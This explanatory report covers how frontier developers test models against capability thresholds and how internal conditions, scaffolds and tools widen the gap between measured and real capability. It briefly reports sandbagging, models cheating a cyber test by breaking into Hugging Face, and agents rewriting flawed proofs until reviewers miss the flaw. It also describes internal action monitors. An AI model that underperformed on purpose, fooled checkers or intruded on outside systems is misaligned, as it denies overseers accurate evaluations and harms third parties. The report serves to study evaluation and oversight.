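# Testing frontier AI models against capability thresholds under the conditions developers use internally

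## What does it mean to test a model against a capability threshold?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out the severe harms the company's models could one day make possible, how capable a model would have to be for that to happen, and the protections the company plans to have in place by then. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, and the frameworks became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

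Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the developer should strengthen its safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists such thresholds in nine of them. Each threshold is based on a threat model, which is a specific account of who or what could cause harm with a model, by what route and with what resources. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

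A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background in the field) enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. The help must exceed what they could get from the tools available in 2021. Such a model needs strong safeguards before release.

The same framework has a higher level, "Critical", which calls for safeguards even during development. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

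For AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also gives two ways to meet the threshold. Either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times the computing and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, so a doubled year would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. This is much harder to reach than doubling each researcher's output, because twice the research input need not yield twice the progress.

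### From test results to a determination

These definitions don't include test scores, and developers can't test a model by giving it to a would-be bioterrorist, so they measure proxies. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common approaches. A developer can compare a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. It can test for a particular skill that experts regard as the bottleneck for attackers, such as laboratory technique. Or it can simulate a large part of the threat by having novices attempt a safe proxy for the dangerous sequence of steps, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success is an estimate of how much the model helps.

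At OpenAI, every model within the framework's scope goes through automated tests before deployment. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Slower work, such as expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour or laboratory studies, can then confirm or correct the automated results. These results go to a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The outcome is a threshold determination, the developer's formal judgement of whether a model has reached the threshold.

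Deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold requires judgement. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. Astra had a perfect score on an exploit-writing benchmark, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system, where it turned unknown flaws into working attacks. OpenAI based its conclusion on all of these results together.

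A developer can declare a threshold met before any test shows that a model meets it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met "based on what we expect from future models". One day earlier, the company had published its assessment of Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. In February, Anthropic had already conceded in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that ruling out its earlier AI research threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

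### What a test actually runs

A trained model is a large file of numbers. It does nothing until somebody runs it, and there are many ways to run it. A configuration is a model version together with everything that determines how it works on a task:

- The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes, retry after a failure and work with other copies of itself.
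- The inference budget is the computing, tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) or money that the model may spend on the task.
- The permitted run length matters most for a long run, a task on which the model works for hours or days with little or no human steering.
- Tools might include a web browser, a code interpreter or access to a company's own systems.
- Safeguards include the model's trained refusals and any filters that block its answers.

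A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a biology test, and its score will be a poor measure of its capability. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without the refusals built into the public one.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, whether by better prompts, tools, scaffolds, extra computing or further training. Two very simple techniques are chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in steps before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the model makes N attempts and the tester keeps the best. If a model solves a task on one attempt in five and its attempts are independent, ten attempts will include at least one success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Where success is easy to recognise, as with an exploit that either runs or doesn't, extra inference compute alone can therefore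 take the same model from usually failing to usually succeeding.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked these two techniques. The company thought the risk of having seriously underestimated a model's capabilities was low, and said it had begun to track the omissions.

### Why a result is a lower bound

Testers can conclude more from a model's success than from its failure. If a model breaks into a hardened server once, by its own work, then it can break into that server. If it fails, the tester has learned only that it fails with the scaffold, budget, tools and prompts used, and a configuration nobody tried might work better.

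Let *s*(*M*, *c*) be the success rate of model *M* in configuration *c*. Safety depends on the highest value of *s* across all the configurations that the people or systems in the threat model could realistically put together. A test measures *s* for one or a few of these configurations. The highest value is at least as large as any of those measurements, so the test result is a lower bound on capability.

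The success has to be genuine, because a model that remembers the answer from its training data or finds a way to fool the grader can score above its real ability. The set of configurations to consider is also finite in practice. For example, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, so a method that would cost billions is not relevant.

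OpenAI accepts the principle and describes any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, partly because scaffolds keep improving after the test. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, replied that the whole point of testing is to find an upper bound. The objection is sound, because a developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs grounds to believe that nobody will get dangerous work out of it, and a lower bound doesn't provide them. The developer can, however, test the model in a configuration at least as strong as any that the relevant users will have. If the model fails there, that is good evidence, but not proof, that it will also fail in weaker configurations.

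A model may also deliberately underperform on an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. The result will then underestimate the model's capability, even with a generous budget and a good scaffold.

### Release, test and internal configurations

Whether a test was strong enough depends on which configuration of the model it is compared with. Customers get the release configuration, evaluators measure the test configuration, and the developer's own staff and agents use the internal configuration for real work. A developer may have several of each, and a customer with special access may have a stronger version than an ordinary subscriber. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws a related distinction between research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment for employees' practical work, and external deployment.

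The three configurations often can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, because one can be stronger than another on one dimension and weaker on a different one. A test of a helpful-only model is stronger than the release in that it removes refusals customers would meet. But the same test may stop after a few hours, while the developer's engineers leave the model running for days. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra came from a restricted access tier for defensive security work, which the company noted was "not the default production configuration". The test was therefore stronger than the ordinary release, but it is still unclear how it compared with what OpenAI's staff could run.

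The following example is invented. A developer gives one model the same set of cyber tasks in all three configurations.

| | Release | Test | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | All in place | Removed | Partly lifted |
| Budget per task | $5 | $50 | $2,000 |
| Longest run | 1 hour | 8 hours | 5 days |
| Tools | Code interpreter | Code interpreter, standard security tools | The same, plus the company's own tools and computing cluster |
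| Tasks solved | 20% | 35% | 60% |

The developer has decided in advance that a score of 50% will count as reaching the capability threshold. Based on the test result of 35%, it concludes that the model has not reached the threshold. It may even call the test cautious, since the model scored 15 percentage points higher in it than under customers' conditions. Based on the internal result of 60%, it would conclude that the model has reached the threshold and needs stronger safeguards, even though the model's weights are the same in every column.

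### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the same model achieves in a stronger configuration. For a comparison with internal use, it is the success rate in the internal configuration minus the success rate in the test configuration, for the same model on the same tasks:

*G* = *s*(*M*, internal) − *s*(*M*, test)

In the example *G* is 60 − 35, or 25 percentage points. The release score doesn't enter into it.

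*G* can be negative. If the tasks had been in biology and the staff's version of the model had kept its refusals, the helpful-only test might have produced 35% and the internal configuration 10%. *G* also depends on how hard the tasks are. If both configurations solve nearly everything, or nearly nothing, the gap will be close to zero even if the internal set-up helps a lot on tasks of medium difficulty. Scores from small task sets are also noisy. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 35% has a standard error of about 11 points, so a developer would need more tasks or repeated attempts before drawing strong conclusions from a gap of 25 points.

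A developer can allow for the gap without measuring it afresh each time by keeping a safety margin between the measured result and the threshold. With a margin of 10 points, the developer in the example would act once a test score reached 40%, so it would still miss the model that scored 35%. A margin of 20 points would catch this model. To catch every model with the same gap, the margin has to be as large as the gap, 25 points. Somebody therefore has to estimate the gap first, which is not easy. Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", and the company admitted in 2024 that it could not confidently predict such buffers with its techniques. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a blunter precaution in which the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

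### The time gap

Developers also have newer models than the public does. This time gap differs from an elicitation gap, where the model is the same but the configuration changes. People easily confuse the two when they talk about labs being "ahead" of what customers can use.

For example, OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then OpenAI was training and evaluating the model internally, and on 1 September it was still planning the release. In November it was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on how it covers unreleased models and another on the review that comes before internal deployment.

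Suppose the hypothetical developer trains a second model, which solves 55% of the tasks in the unchanged test configuration. The rise from 35% to 55% comes from the new model, and the developer will detect it by running the usual test before staff start using that model. Testing earlier would not reveal the 25 points that the first model gains from the larger budget, the longer run and the internal tools. To find that gain, the developer has to test the first model again under those conditions.

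## How do developers run models internally, compared with the public versions?

Nobody outside a frontier developer can fill in the internal column of a table like the invented one above. Companies describe their public versions in product documentation and their tests in the reports that accompany new models, but none appears to have published a full account of how its own staff run a model. The public evidence on internal use consists of scattered company figures, a few incidents, and papers by outside researchers, who have had to infer a good deal.

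Kwon and Casper (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They argue that internal systems have fewer safeguards, wider permissions and more freedom to call on other AI systems, and that staff can change settings customers can't access. They hedge most of these claims with "often", "can" and "in some cases", and support them largely with executives' public statements and earlier research.

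*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, covers similar ground and states its own limits more openly. It calls its account of internal systems "speculative" and says that no public evidence shows what resources and permissions those systems have. Developers have since published figures that settle some of these points.

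Both papers define internal deployment as making a system available only inside the company that built it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes publicly available models if the developer relies on them for work such as AI research or maintaining its own infrastructure. This broader definition suits the question here better because the narrower one would leave out every publicly available model.

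### Safeguards

Developers do run models without the public safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that guardrail-free versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, together with a more capable unreleased model, had cheated on a cyber test by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*). Because this was a test configuration, we can infer little from it about what an OpenAI engineer uses on an ordinary day. Kwon and Casper write that companies often use helpful-only models for research and development, and Stix and colleagues describe experiments with them as normal industry practice. Neither paper establishes how many staff have access to such models.

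Stix and colleagues also give two reasons to expect weaker safeguards on models used internally: safeguards often make a model less capable, and a company has less to lose from a bad answer to an employee than from one to a customer.

The inference is stronger for AI research. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. Fable 5 doesn't respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry, and it gives deliberately degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic's researchers do that work themselves, and by the company's count Claude leads about a quarter of it, so they are unlikely to use a version that deliberately gives them worse help. Tests of the public Fable 5 would therefore probably underestimate what the same model does for Anthropic's staff.

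Some of Anthropic's controls are stricter inside the company than outside. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, according to Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action its agents take on its most-used internal platform before the action goes ahead. In August 2026, the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. The monitor blocks so few actions that it probably reduces the agents' capability very little.

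OpenAI's restrictions on Astra had a larger effect. After the company found in August that the model might have Critical cyber capability, researchers could run it only in higher-security environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the training work it analysed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week. Much of that computing went to other models. Developers can tighten internal conditions within days, so a test that matched them in July might not have matched them in August.

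### Scaffolds

Staff often use the same products that customers buy. OpenAI links the rise in experiments per researcher to the adoption of Codex, its commercial coding agent. Charnock and colleagues quote the company as saying that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug a training run. Kwon and Casper give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an example of an internal system when it is configured to access the company's own code.

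Any advantage would have to come from what staff add to these products. Kwon and Casper suggest that some staff can rewrite the standing instructions a model receives, adjust its behavioural guidelines or connect it to other internal tools. That is plausible, but customers build on the products too. When Anthropic sorted Claude Code sessions into nine types of work, one type was orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines. Anthropic also surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025 for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* and concluded that organisations had moved well beyond chat and single-step automation. Anthropic sells such agents and has an interest in that conclusion, but it would be surprising if no customer had built a good scaffold. A security firm that works only on cyber agents may well have a better scaffold for finding software flaws than an AI developer's research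 staff.

No public study compares a developer's internal scaffold with the best one outside. The claim that internal scaffolds are stronger is therefore only plausible.

### Inference budget

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices it charges outside customers, and that the 90th percentile was above $7,000. At the start of the year, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. Transformer reports that OpenAI also disclosed a hundredfold increase, over six months, in the share of its computing devoted to writing internal AI code.

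These amounts are per person per day, while an evaluator sets a budget per task. A researcher who spreads $600 over 30 small jobs spends $20 on each, which a well-funded test could easily match. Few tests are likely to reproduce the conditions when a researcher spends $7,000 on a single hard problem. OpenAI hasn't said which is typical.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* also quotes a much larger figure from the commentator Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public. Wildeford gives no source in the quoted passage. One ten-thousandth of $600 a day is six cents, which might be about right for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions, but not for a software company that runs agents for hours.

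Customers can also buy more inference. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offer five levels of reasoning effort, the highest called "max", and a business that pays by the token can run as many attempts as it can afford, within the provider's usage limits. According to OpenAI's figures, its researchers have far more inference than an ordinary subscriber is likely to use, though a rich and determined customer might be able to buy as much.

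### Run length

There is less evidence about run length than about the other points of comparison. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the public version of Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds at a stretch without human intervention. Stretches at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. No developer seems to have published the same measurement for its own staff's use.

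OpenAI sorted the tasks its researchers gave to agents by how long a human would need for them. In more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band, a person had intervened at least once. An agent may finish such a task much faster than a person would, so the bands don't measure how long agents run. The finding is still evidence against the idea that researchers routinely hand over a day's work and come back to a finished result.

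Long runs do happen in research projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic project from April 2026 in which nine agents worked in parallel, shared their findings through a forum and accumulated 800 hours of work. That averages 89 hours per agent, though not necessarily in one unbroken run. The project shows that Anthropic can run agents this way, but not how often its staff do so.

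### Tools and permissions

Customers can't buy access to a developer's private code, computing cluster or training runs. Kwon and Casper say that internal systems can have access to all of these, including the ability to change experimental code and launch training runs. Stix and colleagues also consider systems that could alter their own oversight mechanisms or those of their successors, but only as a possibility if a company set no limits.

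OpenAI has since documented part of it. Its researchers increasingly use agents to monitor training and evaluation runs and to troubleshoot its research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Agents would almost certainly need to see internal systems to do this work. It is less clear how much they are allowed to change without approval. Charnock and colleagues want developers to state whether they forbid agents to put code into production on their own, use computing clusters or modify model weights. Outsiders mostly don't know whether developers forbid these things.

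How much these permissions matter depends on the threat model. Access to a training cluster helps a model do AI research and would help it sabotage the developer. It would help much less with an attack on a hospital's network, and it has no obvious use for a novice trying to grow a pathogen.

Public products are also starting to let agents act without asking the user as a standard feature. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most paying subscribers from 14 August 2026. In this mode a classifier, rather than the user, approves most of the agent's actions, somewhat like the monitor on Anthropic's internal platform.

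### Number of agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September. OpenAI measures agents' working time. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, or about 25 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than people did. A growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, including subagents.

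Developers have documented very large-scale internal use but have said much less about how agents cooperate. Thirty thousand agents could be working on 30,000 separate jobs, in which case a test with one agent would fairly represent the capability applied to each job. They could also be working in a few thousand teams. Anthropic ran agents as a team in its April project, and OpenAI's count of subagents shows that some agents delegate work, but neither company has published how many agents usually share a task.

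### Unreleased models

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that developers typically use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. *Over eight months of progress in two* dates the announcement to 7 April 2026, so internal use must have begun by 24 February. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", after a 24-hour window for testing its alignment. Even after the announcement, only a small group of customers could use it.

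Such delays are not new. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. OpenAI also finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024.

In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models so powerful that some employees wanted to keep future ones inside the company or stop training. According to Daily Sabah's summary, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to prove hundreds of other results. Axios relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources. In their replies, as reported by Daily Sabah, the companies discussed safety and possible release delays but not how capable the models were.

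There is firmer evidence that stronger unreleased models exist. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly that the company had shown METR benchmark scores for unreleased models. Including those models raises the estimated pace of Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times its earlier rate, thezvi notes. OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use over safety concerns and later resumed using it with better safeguards, Transformer reports.

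All of these are different models from the ones on sale, so they are good evidence of a time gap between internal and public models but no evidence of how much more capability developers can elicit from the same model.

### What developers keep private

Anthropic has itself argued for more openness. In *When AI builds itself*, it wrote that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the existing evidence of this kind as "patchy, voluntary releases".

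METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the best access outsiders have had so far. According to the passages thezvi quotes, METR saw scores for internal models, how much the agents spent on the benchmark tasks, and Anthropic's spending on agent inference over time. This is close to the data needed to compare internal and test budgets. But Anthropic had the right to redact the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

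McCandlish acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The second concern is serious for anyone worried about the pace of AI development, though it applies more to training methods than to details such as the length of a typical agent run.

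Charnock and colleagues say developers should disclose what share of internal inference goes to the models that do AI research and other sensitive work, because extra inference can raise a model's capability far beyond what its training alone would suggest. They also want developers to disclose whether models usually run unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Neither item is among the four priorities they pick as placing little burden on companies. Those are how internal models' capabilities differ from public ones, which behaviours the developer monitors, what safeguards it has, and how much of the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Their full list also omits the budget per task and the scaffold. A developer could satisfy all four priorities and still leave an evaluator unable to reproduce its internal configuration.

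Some of this may be in the reports on internal use that developers file privately with California. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. How much the public learns from this depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

### Are internal conditions really stronger?

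Researchers at a frontier developer have clear advantages over ordinary subscribers. They have fewer advantages over a well-funded company that builds its own agents, and the evidence for these is weaker.

| | Compared with an ordinary subscriber | Compared with the best-equipped customer |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Fewer refusals: documented for some tests, inferred for daily work | Probably fewer, though some customers have special access |
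| Scaffold | Plausibly stronger | Unknown, and may be weaker outside AI research |
| Inference budget | Much larger per person: documented at OpenAI | Unknown, since customers can buy large amounts |
| Run length | Plausibly longer | Unknown |
| Tools and permissions | Access to the developer's own systems: partly documented | The same advantage, mainly relevant to AI research |
| Number of agents | Far more in total: documented | Plausibly more, but unknown per task |

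The premise is best supported for AI research, where the private tools, lifted restrictions and large number of agents are all relevant to the task. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the best-supported difference is the lack of refusals, which a test of a helpful-only model already captures. Any difference that such a test misses would have to come mostly from scaffolds, larger budgets, longer runs and teams of agents. No developer has published the per-task figures needed to compare these conditions.

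## How much do scaffolds and tools add to what a model can do?

Outsiders can't measure a developer's internal scaffold, but they can run one model in two public scaffolds and compare the scores. In the largest recent comparisons, the score rose by 25 points or more. Gains were much smaller in other comparisons, and some of the improvements came partly from extra compute or from the people who set up the task.

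### How a scaffold raises performance

A language model reads and writes text. It can take in only a limited amount at once, known as its context window, and it keeps nothing between requests unless the ordinary software around it, called a scaffold, passes it back. The scaffold chooses what to put in the window, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results.

Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, describe a scaffold that combines most of the usual techniques. Google DeepMind built it for research mathematicians on top of its standard Gemini models, with no special training. In the paper's worked example, a user wants an upper bound on the area of a sofa that can get around both left-hand and right-hand corners, a variant of an old geometry problem. The work goes roughly like this:

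1. A coordinating agent agrees on goals with the user and splits the problem into a literature review, a program for computing bounds and a large search that uses the program. Each part goes to a different agent, which can concentrate on a smaller problem.
2. The agents write their results to shared files. The agent that runs the search can load the program from there, even if the conversation that produced it would no longer fit in a context window.
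3. Coding agents run their programs instead of guessing what the output would be, and the search runs on many cloud machines at once.
4. A coding agent can't mark a program as finished until it passes its tests and a reviewer agent accepts it.
5. If the program keeps failing, the record of the failure stays on file, and the coordinator can try another approach or ask the user for a hint.

Copies of the model can also pursue rival approaches. When the mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the system an open problem in group theory, it started one line of work to prove the claim and another to disprove it.

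Checking and retrying matter most on long tasks, where small chances of error add up. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will finish without an error about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the scaffold catches every error and gives the model one independent retry, the chance of failing a step drops from 5% to 0.25%, and the model will finish the task about 95% of the time (0.9975²⁰).

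Real checkers are imperfect. Zheng and colleagues found that when an agent can't repair a flawed argument, it sometimes rewrites the argument until the reviewer agents no longer detect the flaw. In other cases the agents never reach agreement, and their reasoning gets worse with each round.

### What tools and private data add

Better prompts can only draw out what a model learned in training, while tools can also supply facts missing from its training data, do calculations it couldn't do reliably in text, and measure how well its ideas work.

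In the Google team's internal tests, the co-mathematician turned the core of a geometric tiling problem into a standard type of logic puzzle and passed it to existing solver software. Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was far harder. The harness for that test let Gemini run code, but didn't let it easily develop and test a larger program. On another problem, the co-mathematician looked up the exact wording of theorems in published papers. The models without literature access tried to apply more general theorems and couldn't match the conditions of those theorems to the problem.

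*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) measures how much a search for relevant research adds to DeepEvolve, a system that improves an algorithm over repeated rounds. On a molecular prediction task, the starting algorithm scored 0.791. DeepEvolve reached 0.797 without the search and 0.815 with it, so the search quadrupled a small gain. On a circle-packing problem, the score rose from 0.389 to 2.735 without the search and to 2.981 with it, so the model could make about 90% of the improvement without outside research.

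Private data can help in the same way. If a question depends on how busy a company's servers were last month, no prompt will enable a model to answer it without the records.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

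ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results from two harnesses. The foundation's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets long, this harness replaces the earlier part with a summary (compaction) so the model can continue.

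| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

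Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, but these came at different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort in both, Astra scored about 36 points higher in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

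Extra inference can't explain this result, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every effort level. When both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

OpenAI had already found the likely cause in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI wants its models to score well, but ARC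 Prize found an even larger effect in its own runs with Astra.

Memory loss might also explain why the table shows Astra doing worse in the Standard harness with a little reasoning than with none. With reasoning switched off, a model may do more of its thinking in the notes, which the harness keeps.

The comparison shows that a test can greatly understate what even the release configuration can do if its harness leaves out something the model relies on. It is not evidence of a secret internal advantage, since ARC Prize documents both harnesses in its public testing repository and OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. The stronger harness is therefore closer to what customers already have.

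ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, since a common interface makes it easier to compare models from different companies. But a minimal common harness is a poor choice for a threshold determination, because the developer needs to know what one model can do in the set-ups people will use.

Comparisons between models can also mislead when the models run in different harnesses. TNW acknowledged that its coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, about 55 points above Sol. The other 37 points of the published 92-point gap come from running Astra with the Provider Adapter at its best setting.

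Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a still larger effect. It reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own software, against ARC Prize's official score of 30.16%. If the self-reported score comes from the public games, it isn't directly comparable with the official one, which uses a restricted set.

### The AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath

Google's co-mathematician also outperformed its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. It solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 19%. The research organisation Epoch AI ran the test and published the result in May 2026. Epoch entered the problems itself, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them.

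The difference of 29 points is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is roughly 9 even with only 48 problems. But the scaffold wasn't the only thing that changed. Epoch's usual harness provides a Python interpreter and caps the number of tokens. The co-mathematician had no cap on tokens or model calls and could work for up to 48 hours. Its agents could also use Gemini Deep Think, a separate reasoning system.

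Zheng and colleagues credit the gain to parallel lines of work, enforced reviews and tools, but acknowledge that their system probably cost more to run than those tested before. Measuring how much the scaffold contributed would require giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the same budget in a simpler set-up, for example by letting it make many attempts. Without that comparison, the 29-point gain is best attributed to the system as a whole, including any extra spending.

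The package didn't help on every problem. The co-mathematician solved three that no earlier system had solved, but failed on two that at least one had.

### AlphaEvolve inside Google

The best-documented scaffold that a developer has used on its own infrastructure is AlphaEvolve. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, a user starts by supplying a working program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score. The system then repeats a loop:

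1. It picks an earlier program from a database to improve, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material.
3. A Gemini model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The program and its score go into the database for later rounds.

The original version used a fast model to produce many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. The search can work even if most proposals are useless, because the evaluator filters them out. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, so the search is less likely to get stuck on one approach.

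The team removed parts of the system one at a time on two mathematical tasks to see which mattered. In one version, the model received the same starting program every time, so it couldn't build on its earlier successes. In another, the prompt left out the background material. On one of the tasks, the team also tried using a single small model and limiting edits to one part of the program. Each change made the results significantly worse. The team published the results as curves averaged over three runs, without a figure for each part's contribution.

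Google also put AlphaEvolve's code into production:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity across Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve developed the rule with a simulator built on records of Google's own workloads.
- A better way to divide up matrix multiplications made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster on average. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, and the optimisation took days instead of months of engineering work.
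- Changes to low-level code made FlashAttention, a core operation in many language models, 32% faster in one configuration.

These are Google's own measurements, and they compare AlphaEvolve's code with what human engineers and existing software had produced, not with what Gemini could have done in a simpler scaffold. The ablations are less precise but give better evidence about the scaffold's contribution.

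Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now regularly uses the system to design its next AI chips. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, whereas earlier work had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the excess data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The post is partly an advertisement for a cloud service and doesn't mention failures.

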